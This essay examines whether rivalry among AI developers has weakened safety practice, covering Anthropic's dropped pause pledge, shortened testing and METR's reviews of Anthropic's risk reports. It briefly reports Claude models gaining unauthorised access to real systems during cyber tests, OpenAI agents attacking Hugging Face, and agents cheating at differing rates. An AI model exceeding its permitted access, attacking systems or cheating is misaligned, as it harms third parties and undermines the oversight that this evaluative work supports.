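Critics of OpenAI's provision included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic already had a similar provision in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent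 precautions.

Both companies evidently expected rivals to put pressure on their safeguards. The provisions alone don't show that either has given way.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy and gave rivalry as the main reason. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to commit alone if "competitors are blazing ahead".

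This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of its rivals, but rivalry was not the only reason. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also blamed slow government action and tests that could not settle whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic might also have needed security that did not exist. The research institute RAND considers its highest standard for protecting a model's weights "currently not possible".

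A company with no competitors would have faced the same poor tests and the same thieves, but it could have kept its promise by waiting. Rivalry made waiting harder, though it was probably not the only pressure, since a monopolist with investors and data centres to pay for would also dislike a long pause.

Anthropic was also responding to a situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals moved ahead. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Companies may overestimate such threats, much as structural biologists overestimated their chances of being beaten.

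Version 3.0 replaces the old promise with three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
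| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk | Precautions at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these commitments would require Anthropic to wait if it were in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation that most worries critics of rivalry. The leading American developers are so closely matched that the first commitment may seldom apply. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

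Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy but came to view it more favourably. They think a company should be honest about what it will do rather than leave in place a promise it would break. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that it did not weaken any existing precaution. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires regular Risk Reports, which explain why Anthropic considers its models safe enough and can cover unreleased models.

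They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading developer would have been a dramatic warning to governments and would have attracted more attention than a report in which the developer acknowledges high risk but defends the release.

They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Competitors did copy Anthropic when its rules became stricter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have now done so. This is some of the best evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top", but competitors can also copy Anthropic when it loosens its rules.

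### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

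Constantin lists three charges from the Center's announcement: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning about it, that it dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge is accurate, though the claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because the company published the new policy with a long explanation. The first charge describes a company that races while warning about racing, a description Amodei largely accepts.

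Twelve days later, Amodei defended the strategy. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he thinks even the best of those practices are badly inadequate.

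The statement shows that people who usually disagree about AI distrust Anthropic's motives. But it offers little evidence, beyond the policy change it cites, that rivalry makes the company careless.

Insiders are better placed to judge motives. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), supported Coxon but also said that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The employees who signed the July statement on pacing also said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any developer from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's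 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. However, these are general statements about priorities and don't identify a test that somebody skipped.

### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

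In 2025, OpenAI made automated tests the standard check on every model covered by its framework. Its safety advisers can then ask for a "deep dive", which might include laboratory trials or experts trying to misuse the model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that better reasoning methods let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up.

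A company can test each release less without testing less overall. If its testing staff stays the same size and it goes from one release a year to four, each release gets a quarter of the time. Small updates may also need fewer checks than a completely new model. But the company could have hired more testers or released fewer models, and competition is a likely reason to release often. OpenAI's explanation and the critics' may therefore both be right.

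Late or missing safety documents are easier to verify but are weaker evidence of how careful a company was. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety document, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card about six weeks later. A company can finish its tests and be slow to write them up, so a missing document might reflect poor organisation. But if the tests were complete, publishing the results before release would have taken little time.

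By 2026 some tests had also become inadequate because they were too easy for the newest models. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave it a minimal set of 38 difficult software tasks to get a quick estimate of the most it could do (METR, 2026). METR couldn't find an upper limit because it didn't have enough hard tasks. It thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. More time might have helped METR write harder tasks, but even a company with no rivals would have lacked a ready-made test.

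A simple mistake can also look like haste. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

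One of the incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed it, partly because the company was hurrying to disclose the incidents. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. Nothing it published links the faulty set-up to a rival's release.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

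Outside reviewers can judge whether a company's precautions are good enough without knowing why the company chose them. In October 2026 METR published a review of the argument in Anthropic's August Risk Report that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk as of July was probably low.

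They based that conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. The company's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. If the models were safe mainly because their capabilities were limited, they will become less safe as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

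Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Because Anthropic had less reason to block good news than bad, their criticism is more persuasive than their reassurance.

Competition may not be why Anthropic's evidence is so weak. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model has no harmful aims, so a single government project might have produced an equally weak argument. Competition matters more to what a developer does next, because one without rivals could stop improving its models until it had better evidence.

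METR's later work relates more directly to rivalry. In November it published two studies of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

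In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information it removed "could accelerate other AI developers", so by its own account, rivalry limited what the public could check. The decision is hard to condemn outright, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous, but a company could also use this reason to hide embarrassing evidence.

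Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence counts against the suspicion that it is merely friendly, but it can't force the company to do anything.

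### Companies that held back

Some leading developers have delayed valuable models despite competitive pressure. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model capable of finding more than 10,000 weaknesses in supposedly secure computer networks. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Meta says it delayed its Muse agent to make it safer, and Anthropic has postponed a training run.

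These decisions show that companies have some freedom to be careful, though a developer gives up less than it appears to by withholding a model from customers if it can still use the model for research. By June Anthropic was preparing to release Mythos 5, which generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about six weeks after it disclosed the attack. Three days after the release, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at top speed for much longer.

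Moving researchers or compute from capability work to safety work would be a larger commitment. Amodei said that admitting embedded evaluators would be part of a broader push to "redouble efforts" on safety. Figures for how Anthropic divided its staff and compute before and after he said this would show whether it had followed through.

Differences between companies are also evidence that rivalry does not make every developer careless. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The three companies with failing grades were xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. AI agents from different developers also cheat at widely different rates. Competition in the industry did not force Meta and xAI to move in opposite directions, so how each company is managed must matter.

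But the companies never all faced the same pressure. Those with failing grades are generally behind the leaders, and in one version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, weak teams take the fewest precautions. The failing companies may also have less money for safety. The ranking also depends partly on the judges' values. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

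### How to tell whether rivals are the cause

If developers skimped on safety only because they feared falling behind, they should welcome laws that require all of them to do more. According to the Axios article on slowing the race, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Such laws would generally also cover OpenAI's American competitors, so fear of those competitors can't fully explain its opposition. Cost, or a dislike of supervision, explains it better, although OpenAI could still worry about Chinese developers or different rules in each state. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

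Direct evidence would have to come from testing records. For each major model, an auditor could record when it was ready for testing, how much testing the developer planned and completed, and when the developer released it. The auditor could then compare releases that came just after a rival's surprise launch with the developer's other releases. If a developer cut planned testing from 30 days to 15 in the week after a competitor released a better model, rivalry would be a more likely explanation than general optimism or a tight budget.

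The original plans matter because companies may speed up at the same time for reasons other than rivalry, such as the arrival of new chips. The auditor would also have to measure more than days of testing, since automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. It could usefully record the hours experts spent on each model, the planned tests the company dropped, and the serious faults that emerged after release.

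Even good records would take time to accumulate. Suppose five developers each release three major models a year, and testing time typically varies by about 15 days between releases. After two years the auditor would have 30 releases. If half of them followed a surprise launch, the difference in average testing time between the two groups would have a standard error of about 5.5 days. The auditor would probably detect a cut of 15 days but miss a cut of five. Release dates are public, but only the developers know when testing began and what they left out. Embedded evaluators would therefore have to start recording those details now.
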